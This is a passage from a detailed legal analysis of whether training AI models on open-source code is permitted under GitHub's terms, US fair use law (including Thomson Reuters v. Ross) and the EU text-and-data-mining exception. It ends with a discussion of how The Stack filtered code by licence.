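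GitHub would reply that its subscribers pay for a tool, not for anyone's code. That is a reasonable description when Copilot writes new code, but less so when it reproduces someone's function nearly word for word. Even if the terms permit the training, it is doubtful that they permit such output, because the subscriber can take the code and use it anywhere.

The terms define "GitHub" to include its affiliates and contractors, so Microsoft, as GitHub's owner, could probably rely on the permission for work on GitHub's service. OpenAI might claim to be a contractor when it helps to build Copilot, but it also offered Codex to its own customers, which is hard to describe as providing GitHub's service.

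These terms give almost no rights to companies unconnected to GitHub. They let users view and fork public repositories only through the site's own functions, so they don't cover a company that clones a repository and trains a model on its own servers. That company must rely on the open-source licence or a legal exception such as fair use.

The permission GitHub gets through its terms, like a licence, covers only what the uploader had the right to give. Many projects accept patches by email or do their work on another site, and a single maintainer or an enthusiastic user then puts a copy on GitHub. The other authors may never have opened a GitHub account. The terms make the uploader responsible for having the necessary rights. This may give GitHub a claim against the uploader, but it does not give GitHub permission from the other authors, so GitHub is in the same position as any other developer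 with respect to their code.

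## Thomson Reuters v. Ross and fair use in the United States

In the United States, fair use under section 107 of the Copyright Act is the main alternative to an open-source licence for developers who can't rely on GitHub's terms of service. If fair use covers training, developers need no permission to make the training copies, so the licence's grant and notice condition don't matter for those copies.

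Courts judge fair use separately for each act, so a court could excuse a company's private training copies and still hold the company liable for publishing the same files as a data set. The company has to prove fair use, and it seldom knows before a lawsuit whether it will succeed, because the result depends heavily on the facts.

### The four factors

Section 107 lists four factors for courts to weigh. The first is the purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new, with a different purpose or character. In *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original will usually count against the copier, unless the copying has some other justification.

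The second factor, the nature of the copyrighted work, makes it easier to defend copying a telephone directory or a program than copying a novel. For the third factor, courts compare the amount copied with the whole work and with what the copier's purpose required. The fourth factor is the effect on the market for the work or on its value, and judges consider what would happen if many people did what the defendant did.

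### What Ross copied

On 29 September 2026, the court hearing Thomson Reuters v. Ross became the first federal appeals court to apply these factors to AI training. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court opinions. Its editors write headnotes, which briefly summarise the points of law in an opinion and link to the relevant passages. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine to compete with Westlaw. Lawyers could type in a question in plain English and receive relevant passages from about ten million court opinions, which are not under copyright.

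Ross needed examples of questions with good and bad answers to train the search engine. It hired LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, labelled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" answer was most often the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

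Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed its service the next year, citing the cost of the lawsuit. The trial judge at first left most of the dispute to a jury. Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, revised that decision and held that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its use was not fair. He compared 2,830 headnotes with the memo questions and the opinions, and included only those where the question was so close to the headnote, and so different from the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

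### Why Ross lost

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the ruling. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", although Ross had presented it as one about the future of legal AI. She asked only whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether Ross had used them fairly, and she answered both questions with principles that courts had applied to earlier technologies.

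Ross argued that its purpose differed from Westlaw's because Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, whereas Ross used them only in training and showed its customers only public court opinions. *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (Jacobs, 2026) quotes the court as saying that this "intermediate step" arguably made a slight difference. But the court considered the use "minimally transformative, at best" because Westlaw's headnotes help researchers find the law, and Ross used them to build a product that did the same.

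Ross also cited cases that had allowed people to copy whole works. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit let a games company copy Sega's programs to work out how to make its own games run on Sega's console. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports the Third Circuit's reply that copying in such software cases was necessary to reach elements that copyright does not protect. Ross could have written its questions from the free court opinions but used headnotes because that was quicker, and the court wrote that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

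The court applied much the same reasoning to the amount used. Ross pointed out that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, or roughly 22,000. The court held that this was still more than Ross needed and that each headnote was a complete work. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* notes that Bibas had decided this factor in Ross's favour, so Ross did worse on appeal than at trial. The only factor that helped Ross was the nature of the work, which weighed slightly in its favour because headnotes are published and largely factual.

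The effect on the market counted against Ross because Ross set out to replace Westlaw. It compared the two services in its advertisements and charged similar prices, and some law firms switched. The court's summary of its holding relies on Ross's plan to compete directly with Westlaw by using the headnotes "for a highly similar purpose". *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) describes the ruling much more broadly than that summary does, as holding that training is not fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging.

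### Generative AI and the criticism of the ruling

The court said that Ross's system was not generative AI because it "would not create any new expression" and only selected passages that judges had already written. The developer of a coding model can therefore argue that its product does something different from the training data, since it writes new programs. But the court looked beyond the training step to the purpose of the finished product, and that method could apply to any model. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers expected parties in other AI cases to test the ruling's reach almost immediately. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rightholders, gave its view in the title of an article, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026).

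Authors Alliance, which favours broad fair use, had supported Ross. Its brief, quoted in Practice Source's *ROSS is Boss Says Amicus Filing*, warned that the trial court's reasoning "could inhibit countless legitimate activities" that fair use had long protected. After the decision, Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objected that the court had done "a disservice to fair use" and misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, because protecting the wording would in effect protect the idea.

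The objection about merger is partly persuasive, because Westlaw's instructions left its editors limited choice. They were told to be concise, to keep headnotes to 800 characters where possible and generally to follow the opinion's language. The court answered that editors still had to decide which points, facts and reasoning to include. It left open whether a headnote that copies an opinion word for word would be original, since none of the 2,243 headnotes did so.

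Merger matters even more for software, because there may be only two or three sensible ways to write a short function. If other courts apply the doctrine as narrowly as the Third Circuit did, copyright will protect more short functions, and model developers will need a licence or a defence for more of the code they copy.

The ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, but not those in California or New York, where copyright owners have filed most of the large AI cases. The Third Circuit is not generally hostile to fair use. In April 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026), it held that an online research platform would probably succeed with a fair use defence for copying privately owned building standards. Ross has until 28 December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court for review, unless a request for rehearing or an extension moves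 the deadline.

### Bartz and Kadrey

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for developers of generative models, both in cases about books. In the first, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic had bought printed books in bulk, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. Judge William Alsup held that training its Claude models was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative", comparing the models to a reader who studies books to write something different. He also allowed the scanning, because each digital copy replaced a paper one that Anthropic had bought and then destroyed. But he held that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, whatever Anthropic later did with them.

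That left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated copies, with statutory damages of up to $150,000 for each work if the infringement was wilful. It settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, and Mills reports that the settlement was approved in July 2026. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling on training.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which 13 authors had sued over the Llama models. He too considered training highly transformative, but he disagreed with Alsup about harm to the market. Alsup had dismissed authors' fear of competition from generated books, likening it to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison because a model lets one person produce huge numbers of competing works with very little effort. He called this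 harm "market dilution" and expected it to defeat fair use in many cases. Meta won because the plaintiffs had offered almost no evidence of it.

Chhabria's decision covers only those 13 authors. He left open a separate claim that Meta distributed pirated books while downloading them through a file-sharing network. Both rulings came from trial judges, so neither binds other courts.

Alsup and Chhabria also disagreed with Bibas that lost licence fees in a potential market for AI training data should count as harm. Chhabria called the argument circular because an owner loses a fee only if the law requires the developer to pay one. The U.S. Copyright Office's pre-publication report of May 2025 accepted that both dilution and lost licensing could count as harm, and predicted that some training would be fair use and some would not. The Office does not appear to have issued a final version since,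 and no appeals court appears to have decided whether training a generative model is fair use.

| Factor | *Ross* (2026) | *Bartz*, training only (2025) | *Kadrey* (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Against fair use | For | For |
| Nature of the work | Slightly for | Against | Against |
| Amount used | Against | For | For |
| Effect on the market | Against | For | For, because the authors lacked evidence |

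In each case, the side that won on the purpose of the use also won on the amount used and the effect on the market, but lost on the nature of the work. Model developers often stress that code is functional, but these results suggest that they will not win a case on this argument alone.

### Purpose and function in software

The leading case on fair use of software is *Google v. Oracle* (2021). Google wanted programmers who knew Java to be able to write apps for Android phones, so it copied about 11,500 lines of Java's declaring code, which names each function and shows how to call it. Google wrote its own implementing code, which carries out the functions. The Supreme Court assumed that copyright protected the copied lines and held, six to two, that copying them was fair use.

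All four factors favoured Google. The declaring code was bound up with unprotected ideas and with the commands that programmers had learned. Google used it to build a platform for a new kind of device. The copied lines made up only 0.4% of the Java material at issue, and Android was not a substitute for Oracle's product.

Google v. Oracle helps model developers because it confirms that fair use is broader for programs, which are functional, than for novels. But the Court considered declaring code further from the core of copyright than most programs, such as implementing code. Model developers copy whole projects, including declaring code, implementing code, and comments, which can be as expressive as ordinary prose.

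*Sega* may fit training better, since Accolade also copied entire programs to learn how they worked. A developer can argue that a model has to process complete files to learn programming techniques, which copyright does not protect. After *Ross*, an owner would reply that the developer didn't need this file. That reply is stronger when the file has no licence or a copyleft licence, because plenty of permissively licensed code is available instead, much as free court opinions were available to Ross.

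People install the MIT-licensed address parser to split up postal addresses, whereas a coding model writes programs on request. Training on the parser is therefore highly transformative under the reasoning in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. *Ross* probably leads to the same result, since the company isn't building a rival address parser. The company's argument is weaker if the project itself produces code, such as a generator that creates the starting files for a website. The model then serves much the same purpose, and a court that followed *Ross* might find that training on the generator's templates was not very transformative.

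Copying the whole parser need not count heavily against the company. Alsup and Chhabria both accepted that copying complete books was reasonable for the purpose, and they considered how much text reached the public. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies. In *Kadrey*, no test got Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. A developer whose model reproduces long functions would be in a weaker position than Anthropic or Meta.

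### Market harm when the code is free

The parser's author charges nothing for it, so a developer who trains on it without permission does not deprive the author of a sale or a licence fee. This gives the developer an advantage over the defendants in the book cases. Even a judge who, like Bibas, considered the market for training data would find that a licence for this code was free.

But section 107 refers to the *value* of a work as well as its market, and free projects can have commercial value. Tailwind, a widely used toolkit for styling web pages, is under the MIT licence, and the company behind it sells related products that it advertises in the toolkit's documentation. Tailwind's creator, Adam Wathan, said in January 2026 that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although the toolkit was more popular than ever. Wathan, who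 had laid off three of the company's four engineers, blamed AI.

Losses like these would be hard to use as evidence against fair use, because programmers had stopped reading the pages that carried the advertisements, not replaced the toolkit with copies of it. A parser's author would have a better argument if programmers asked a model for an address parser instead of installing the library. On Alsup's view, even that is lawful competition, since anyone may write a new parser. Under Chhabria's theory, it might count against fair use, but the author would need figures linking the fall in users to models trained on the code.

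### Whether the offer of free use helps

A permissive licence helps a developer who relies on fair use show that they obtained the code legitimately. Anthropic's trouble in *Bartz* came from where it got the books, whereas someone who clones an MIT-licensed repository gets the code from a person who has invited everyone to copy it. The Third Circuit also noted that Ross had tried to access Westlaw with the login of a law firm that had invested in Ross, after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. The court wrote that this counted against Ross to whatever extent good faith still matters to fair use. Cloning a public repository involves no such deception. The developer loses this advantage if the publisher had no right to share the code.

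An owner could argue that a company has little excuse for ignoring a free licence. The Second Circuit used a related argument in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), about company scientists who photocopied journal articles. It counted the publishers' lost fees as harm partly because a clearing house had made licences easy to buy. An owner of free code has no fees to lose, and would have to show that the notice itself has value.

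*Google v. Oracle* helps answer this argument, because Java was also available under an open-source licence. Google could have used it free of charge under the GPL but did not want to release its own changes on the same terms, and the Supreme Court still found fair use. The GPL imposes far more conditions than the MIT licence, so Google had a better reason to refuse it than a developer would have to refuse the MIT licence. But the case shows that a developer can refuse an open-source licence and still win on fair use.

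On balance, the offer helps the developer because it makes collecting the code lawful and removes the most obvious kind of market harm. It doesn't show that the author agreed to copying without credit.

### Whether ignoring the notice condition hurts

Breaking a licence condition doesn't by itself defeat fair use. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about a rap parody, the Supreme Court said that a person whose use is otherwise fair needs no permission, and that being refused permission does not count against them. By the same reasoning, failing to meet a licence's conditions should not count against someone whose use is otherwise fair.

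The missing notice could still matter as evidence of bad faith. In *Rogers v. Koons* (1992), the sculptor Jeff Koons had torn the copyright notice off a photograph before sending it to the workshop that copied it, and the Second Circuit treated this as a sign of bad faith. A script that deletes copyright headers also removes notices, but its makers usually want to remove repetitive text, not to hide where the code came from. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court also doubted that bad faith has any role in fair use.

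Authors would have a stronger argument that losing credit reduces the value of their work. In *Weissmann v. Freeman* (1989), the Second Circuit rejected the fair use defence of a professor who had copied a colleague's paper for a course under his own name. The court recognised that scholars write for professional recognition as well as money. Programmers who release free code often have similar motives. The court in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* accepted that attribution can bring a project economic benefits, although that case was not about fair use.

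This argument is weak against private training copies, because a notice kept on a company's own servers gives the author no credit. It is much stronger when a model outputs 300 recognisable lines to a customer without the author's name. The author then loses the credit required by the licence, and the lines may replace the original library in the customer's product. A court could find that the training was fair use but that the output infringed copyright.

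Publishing a data set is also hard to defend as fair use. The data set contains complete, working files that people can use in place of the originals, and its publisher may have added little except filtering. The publisher therefore has good reason to rely on the licences and include the notices. For model weights, the defence probably depends on how much protected code people can extract from them.

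A developer that trains on permissively licensed code and keeps the notices can argue that the licence allowed the copying and, if a court disagrees, that the copying was fair use. Discarding the notices may weaken the licence defence, particularly once the developer publishes a data set or its model reproduces code. The developer would then depend more on fair use, which judges still apply to AI in different ways.

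## The European exception for text and data mining

The European Union has no general fair use rule. Developers who copy code there can instead rely on a specific exception for text and data mining, which does not require a judge to weigh factors case by case. The exception comes from Articles 3 and 4 of *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), which member states had to turn into national law by June 2021. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*, the directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique" for drawing information, such as patterns, trends and correlations, from digital text and data.

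Article 3 is for universities, libraries and similar institutions that mine works for scientific research. Article 4 is open to anyone, including companies, unless the copyright owner has opted out.

### How the two articles treat programs

Each article lists the rights it limits by referring to earlier directives. The list in Article 3 covers rights in databases, ordinary copyright works and press publications, but omits the Software Directive, which sets out the exclusive rights in computer programs. The list in Article 4, which IPPT's *Article 4* reproduces, includes that directive's rights to reproduce a program and to translate, adapt or otherwise alter it.

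A university that trains a coding model therefore can't use the research exception in Article 3 for source code and has to rely on Article 4, as a company would. This puts it at a disadvantage, because owners can opt out of Article 4 but not Article 3. According to White and Bogataj Jančič's *Articles 3-4*, Article 3 also lets researchers keep a copy of what they mined, and neither contracts nor technical protection can prevent this. READMEs and manuals are ordinary text, so the university could mine them under Article 3, but it could mine the code next to them only under Article 4. It is odd that only Article 4 covers code, since it is the narrower exception in most other ways.

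Neither article permits publication. Article 4 covers only reproductions and extractions, and the rights it limits do not include the owner's right to distribute a program to the public. It can cover collecting code, cleaning it and copying it for training, but anyone who publishes a data set needs a licence for the code in it.

### Whether training counts as mining

The EU adopted the directive in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of academics, pointed out that lawmakers could not have fully anticipated generative AI. It concluded that the exception could cover some steps in training a model, but "certainly not all aspects or stages" of the process from preparing a data set to generating output.

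The EU's Court of Justice could settle the question in *Like Company v. Google*. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini, and in April 2025 a Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice. Advocate General Szpunar recommended that the judges reject the two questions about training. He considered them hypothetical, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles.

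Advocate General Szpunar nevertheless answered the hypothetical questions. A press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), reports his view that Article 4 generally permits the use of protected works to train a language model. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) also considered the "three-step test", which confines copyright exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm its owner. He concluded that the test did not require a different reading of Article 4, but warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional.

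The Court often follows such opinions (Cornelißen, 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*), but if it accepts this one in full, it will not rule on training. Digital Policy Alert lists the case as still under deliberation, and the law firm Hannes Snellman expects a decision in 2027.

### Lawful access and keeping copies

Article 4 covers only works that are "lawfully accessible". The Munich Regional Court applied this requirement in July 2026 when it ruled against the music generator Suno. Conventus Law reports that the court regarded access as lawful if a work is freely available online or licensed, but not if getting it means bypassing a barrier. Suno had taken songs from YouTube by bypassing a measure that blocks downloads, so the exception would not have applied even though anyone could listen to the songs on the site. A public repository has no such barrier, since its host provides a download button.

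According to Cornelißen, Szpunar would also exclude obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, from the exception. That standard could help developers who copy mislabelled code. Suppose an engineer uploads a former employer's program to GitHub under an MIT licence that the employer never gave. The licence is invalid, but GitHub is not an obviously illegal source, so the exception may still cover the training copies. A repository that advertises its contents as leaked would be an obviously illegal source.

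The directive lets developers keep the copies only "for as long as is necessary for the purposes of text and data mining" and sets no fixed time limit. A company could probably keep its files while it trains and tests a model, but a permanent archive for unspecified future projects is harder to justify. If the code is under the MIT licence, the company can keep the files indefinitely.

### Reserving rights against mining

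The exception in Article 4 does not apply if the owner has "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for works online. Szpunar accepts a reservation made in robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website crawlers may visit. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar would even accept a reservation in a site's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

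German courts have been considering the same problem in a photographer's case against LAION, a non-profit that compiled a large data set of links to images. The website that hosted his photograph had terms, written in ordinary English, that prohibited automated use. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court held that this prohibition was not machine-readable with the technology available in 2021, when LAION collected the data. The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice. If the test depends on the technology of the time, owners can meet it more easily as technology improves, because a language model can now read a plain-English sentence in a README.

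Programmers who use GitHub do not control the site's robots.txt, so they would have to put a reservation in the repository itself. Most permissive licences contain no reservation. MIT, BSD, ISC and Apache 2.0 do not mention mining, and silence is not an express reservation, so the exception still applies to code under these licences, as it does to code with no licence. In the EU, a developer may therefore be able to train on the large majority of public projects that have no licence, although nobody has permission to redistribute them.

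An author has only a weak argument that a notice condition, by allowing copying only on certain terms, reserves all other uses, including mining. Article 4 requires the owner to reserve mining expressly, and the condition does not mention it. In 2021 Creative Commons took the same view of its own licences, most of which require attribution. The words "All rights reserved", which appear at the top of many BSD licences, are a somewhat better candidate, but they are hard to read as withholding mining when the next sentence permits "redistribution and use".

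### An Unlicense repository and an MIT repository

If a company in Frankfurt trains a model on a colour-conversion script under the Unlicense, the exception means it largely does not have to show that the text works as a licence in Germany. The Unlicense contains no reservation against text and data mining, so the company may clone the script, clean it and train on it even if a court finds the whole text invalid. The validity of the grant does matter if the company publishes the script in a data set.

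If the author adds a "no AI training" note to the README, it contradicts the permission to use the script "for any purpose". Where the public-domain dedication is valid, the author has no rights left to reserve. In Germany the author still has those rights, so a court would have to decide which statement prevails. It might give the note some weight for copies made after the note appeared, because it is newer and more specific, but people who already had the script could point to the permission they received with it.

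The MIT-licensed address parser also contains no reservation. The company can train on it under the exception and drop the header from its private copies, because the notice condition applies only if the company relies on the licence. It would still need the licence, and have to include the notice, to publish the file.

If the parser's author adds a valid reservation but leaves the MIT licence in place, the company loses the exception but still has the licence, which permits copying "without restriction". It must then comply with the notice condition, which probably requires nothing for copies that never leave the company. A reservation therefore has little effect on code that anyone may already copy. An author might do better to put the reservation in the licence file, where a court could read it as one of the licence's terms, but the text would then no longer be the standard MIT licence.

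The MIT licence lets anyone republish the parser, and a fork made before the author added the reservation will not contain it. Article 4 refers to reserving the use of works, not of particular copies, so the author can argue that the reservation covers every fork. A developer who finds only such a fork has no practical way to know about the reservation.

### The AI Act's copyright policy

Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose models on the European market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations of rights under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. This duty has applied since August 2025 and, according to the Act's preamble, extends to models trained outside the EU. It may not cover a small model that only completes code in one programming language.

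Developers who release their weights under an open-source licence are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, but not from this one. They must also publish a summary of their training data. Cornelißen reports that Szpunar sees this summary as a way for owners to check whether a developer respected their reservations. It will probably be of limited use to programmers, because the official template covers data sets and the largest web domains, not individual repositories. An author could not tell from an entry for github.com whether the developer had copied the parser.

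The Act singles out reservations, but the policy must cover copyright law generally, so a company that publishes data sets should also plan how it will keep notices. If a repository has both a reservation and an MIT licence, the company can arguably respect the reservation by relying on the licence instead of the exception. However, a crawler that obeys every opt-out signal will skip the repository anyway.

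Complying with the Act does not protect a developer from copyright claims. Suno argued that it did, but the Munich court rejected the argument because Article 53 refers to copyright law without changing what that law permits. The court also cited the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. According to the Code, signing it "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright".

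### Whether weights contain a copy

The exception covers copies that a developer makes to analyse a work. If the finished weights also contain the work, the developer may need further permission. Courts in Munich and London ruled on this within a week of each other in November 2025.

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the German collecting society for music sued over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in answer to simple prompts. The Munich court held that the memorised lyrics were reproductions and that the exception did not cover them. The same judges explained their reasoning more fully in GEMA's case against Suno, which concerned six compositions.

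Conventus Law reports that the court in that judgment distinguished learning patterns from many works, which the exception is meant to allow, from storing the content of a particular work. When a model's weights hold at least part of a song, the developer has taken over the work and not just analysed it. The court did not require an exact copy. Like the U.S. Copyright Office, it compared this kind of storage to a JPEG file, and it also compared it to an MP3 file, which discards detail that listeners would not notice.

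GEMA proved memorisation by giving Suno's system only the lyrics, title and style of each song. The system returned the original melodies, and the court concluded that they could only have come from the model. GEMA had entered some prompts up to 176 times, but the court considered one matching result per song enough, because repeating the same prompt does not push a model towards a particular answer.

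This test is easy to apply to some coding prompts. If a customer asks for "a function that splits postal addresses" and gets the parser's unusual table of abbreviations, the table must have come from the model. Researchers often test coding models by supplying the first half of a function and checking whether the model completes it. A developer could argue that including part of the protected code in the prompt steers the model. The court treated suggestive prompts differently from open-ended ones, but it had no reason to consider half-finished functions.

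The Munich court went further and held that if current technology cannot prevent memorisation, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all. That is hard to reconcile with Szpunar's view that the exception generally permits training. Szpunar's reading is probably better, because a model does not memorise most of the works it is trained on, and the court could protect owners by holding developers liable for the works it does memorise. Suno can appeal, and no appeal ruling in either Munich case appears to have become public by early December 2026.

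*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the legal blog IPKat, repeats the AI companies' argument about statistical relationships and adds that treating these relationships as reproductions blurs the line between a protected work and auxiliary material. Both versions of the argument are weak for files that the model can reproduce.

In the London case, *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Getty dropped its main copyright claim during the trial because, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, Stability had trained Stable Diffusion outside the UK. Getty then relied on a rule against importing or dealing in an "infringing copy". It argued that the model was such a copy because making its weights in the UK would have infringed copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). The High Court rejected this argument, holding that an infringing copy must contain, or have once contained,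 a copy of the work, and that the weights never had.

The two courts disagreed less than their results suggest. The Munich judges had evidence that the models reproduced particular songs, whereas Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs. An English judge who saw a model produce 300 lines of someone's code might well find that its weights contained a copy. The UK also never adopted the directive, so the London ruling does not interpret the EU exception.

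The judge, Joanna Smith, gave Getty permission to appeal and described the issue as a pure question of law "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" (National Archives, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*). She refused Stability permission to appeal against a separate trade mark finding, according to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* still listed the case as awaiting appeal in May 2026.

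### Releasing weights trained on MIT code

For a company that wants to publish the weights of a model trained on the address parser and thousands of other MIT projects, the competing views have different consequences:

| View | Do the weights contain a copy of the parser? | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Munich court | Yes, if the model memorised it | The MIT permission, with the notice |
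| English High Court | No, if the weights never stored it | No licence to release the weights |
| Getty's argument | Not the deciding question | Training that would have been lawful in the UK |
| Lemley and Cooper, on US law | Only if the parser is easy to extract | The MIT permission, with the notice, for code that is easy to extract |

On the Munich view, the MIT licence permits the company to publish and distribute copies, which the exception does not allow. But the company has to include the author's notice, and it does not know which projects its model has memorised. If it leaves out the notice for the parser, it infringes copyright in Germany even though the training was lawful. Anyone who fine-tunes the model and republishes it has the same duty, and probably knows even less about what the weights contain. This problem doesn't arise under the Unlicense, provided that courts accept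 the text as a licence.

If Getty wins its appeal, a developer could be liable in the UK for importing a model that contains no copies of its training data. A permissive licence would be a strong defence, because training on properly licensed code would not have infringed copyright in the UK. Stripping the notices before training might weaken that defence if a court applied the MIT licence's notice condition to private copies.

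The Munich ruling can apply even when a model's weights are private. Suno offered its model only through a website, and the court held that this communicated the memorised songs to the public, because users could retrieve them with ordinary prompts. The court also held Suno responsible for the output, since its users had only entered open-ended requests. Szpunar would similarly hold the provider of a chatbot that retrieves news articles responsible if reusing their wording is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible measures to prevent this. The same reasoning supports the view that the company running a coding assistant must itself supply the notice when the assistant reproduces the parser.

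The Munich court also ruled on Suno's training in the United States, applying American law and rejecting fair use. Few programmers could bring a similar claim in Germany, because the court based its jurisdiction on a rule for collecting societies, and open-source authors generally do not belong to one. They could still sue over copies in Germany, including weights stored on a German server.

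## The Stack and the Common Pile: training sets filtered by licence

A developer who wants to rely on licences rather than on fair use or the European exception needs software to sort millions of repositories by licence. The result depends on how well the software finds licences and on which ones the developer accepts. The most influential attempt is The Stack, a public collection of source code from BigCode, a research project run by the software company ServiceNow and by Hugging Face, whose website hosts models and data sets. BigCode needed the licences to cover publishing the files as well as training on them.

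### How The Stack sorted repositories

To build *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) took the names of 221 million repositories from a public log of GitHub activity. Between November 2021 and June 2022 they managed to clone 137 million of these. The clones held almost 52 billion files, but only about one in ten was unique.

The log already listed a licence for 26.4 million repositories, whose owners had set it on GitHub's website. The team ran a detection program on the rest, which returned the most likely licences for each repository, with confidence scores. The team found no licence for about 82% of all the repositories. The MIT licence accounted for 9.6%, Apache 2.0 for 2.7%, and the Unlicense for 0.28%. The Unlicense share is roughly 380,000 repositories, close to the Unlicense project's own count.

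A repository counted as permissive only if every licence the program found in it was on BigCode's list. The first list had 19 entries, including MIT, Apache 2.0, ISC, CC0 and the Unlicense. It also mistakenly included the LGPL, MPL and EPL. These weak copyleft licences require people to release their changes to the licensed code on the same terms but let them combine it with closed software. Code under these licences made up less than 0.5% of the Python files. BigCode removed that code and switched to a list of 193 licences based on the work of the Blue Oak Council, a group that rates permissive licences. The new list covers all four public-domain-equivalent texts: the Unlicense, CC0, 0BSD and MIT-0.

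BigCode left out code under the GPL because supporters of copyleft had objected strongly that models and their output might violate the licence's terms. Across the 30 programming languages in the first release, the filter reduced the code from more than 29 terabytes to 3.1 terabytes.

Filtering by licence addresses permission to copy, but it does not meet the conditions of the 193 licences. Kocetkov and colleagues remind users that each file keeps its own licence, and write that the data set includes attribution and licence notices. That is true of files with a copyright header, but many projects put their copyright line only in a separate LICENSE file, which a collection organised by programming language may well omit.

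### What authors could withdraw

BigCode let programmers withdraw their code from The Stack, although a permissive licence doesn't oblige anyone to stop copying when the author asks. Programmers could look up their GitHub username on a page called "Am I in The Stack". To withdraw, they filled in a form and posted a request in a private repository, which proved the account was theirs. BigCode promised to drop all their public repositories from the next version and keep them out of later ones. Anyone who downloaded The Stack had to agree to use the latest version.

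Few authors withdrew their code. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) reports that 44 people had done so when BigCode prepared the data for its 2023 coding model of the same name. Before training the next model, BigCode announced its plans on X and accepted requests until 20 November 2023. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that 91 users and organisations responded. BigCode deleted 1,561 repositories as a result, which removed 22,066 files from a collection of several hundred million. The numbers may be small because few programmers object to training, but many had probably never heard of the project.

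Li and colleagues acknowledge that withdrawing a repository may leave copies of its code in the data set. A permissive licence allows other people to copy the code into their own repositories, and those copies stay unless their owners withdraw too. Withdrawal also does not affect a model that has already been trained. BigCode released StarCoder's weights to the public, and Lozhkov and colleagues note that retracting weights after release is nearly impossible.

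### The cost of leaving code out

Kocetkov and colleagues also tested how much worse a model performs when trained only on permissively licensed code. They trained small models, with 350 million weights each, on Python files. Some training sets contained only files from permissively licensed repositories, while others included files from all repositories, even those without a licence. For each kind of set, the team trained one model on all the files and another after removing near-duplicates, which are files that differ only slightly.

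The models then tried to solve the programming problems in two standard tests, HumanEval and MBPP. The table shows the share of problems for which at least one of 100 attempts worked:

| Python files used for training | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 27.2% | 45.0% |
| Permissive, without near-duplicates | 37.0% | 54.7% |
| All repositories | 36.7% | 53.6% |
| All repositories, without near-duplicates | 44.0% | 61.0% |

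Removing near-duplicates helped the model trained on permissively licensed code about as much as adding all the other code would have. When the team removed near-duplicates from both sets, the model trained on everything still scored six or seven points higher. They later found some test problems in the training files. After they removed these, the gap on HumanEval widened to more than nine points.

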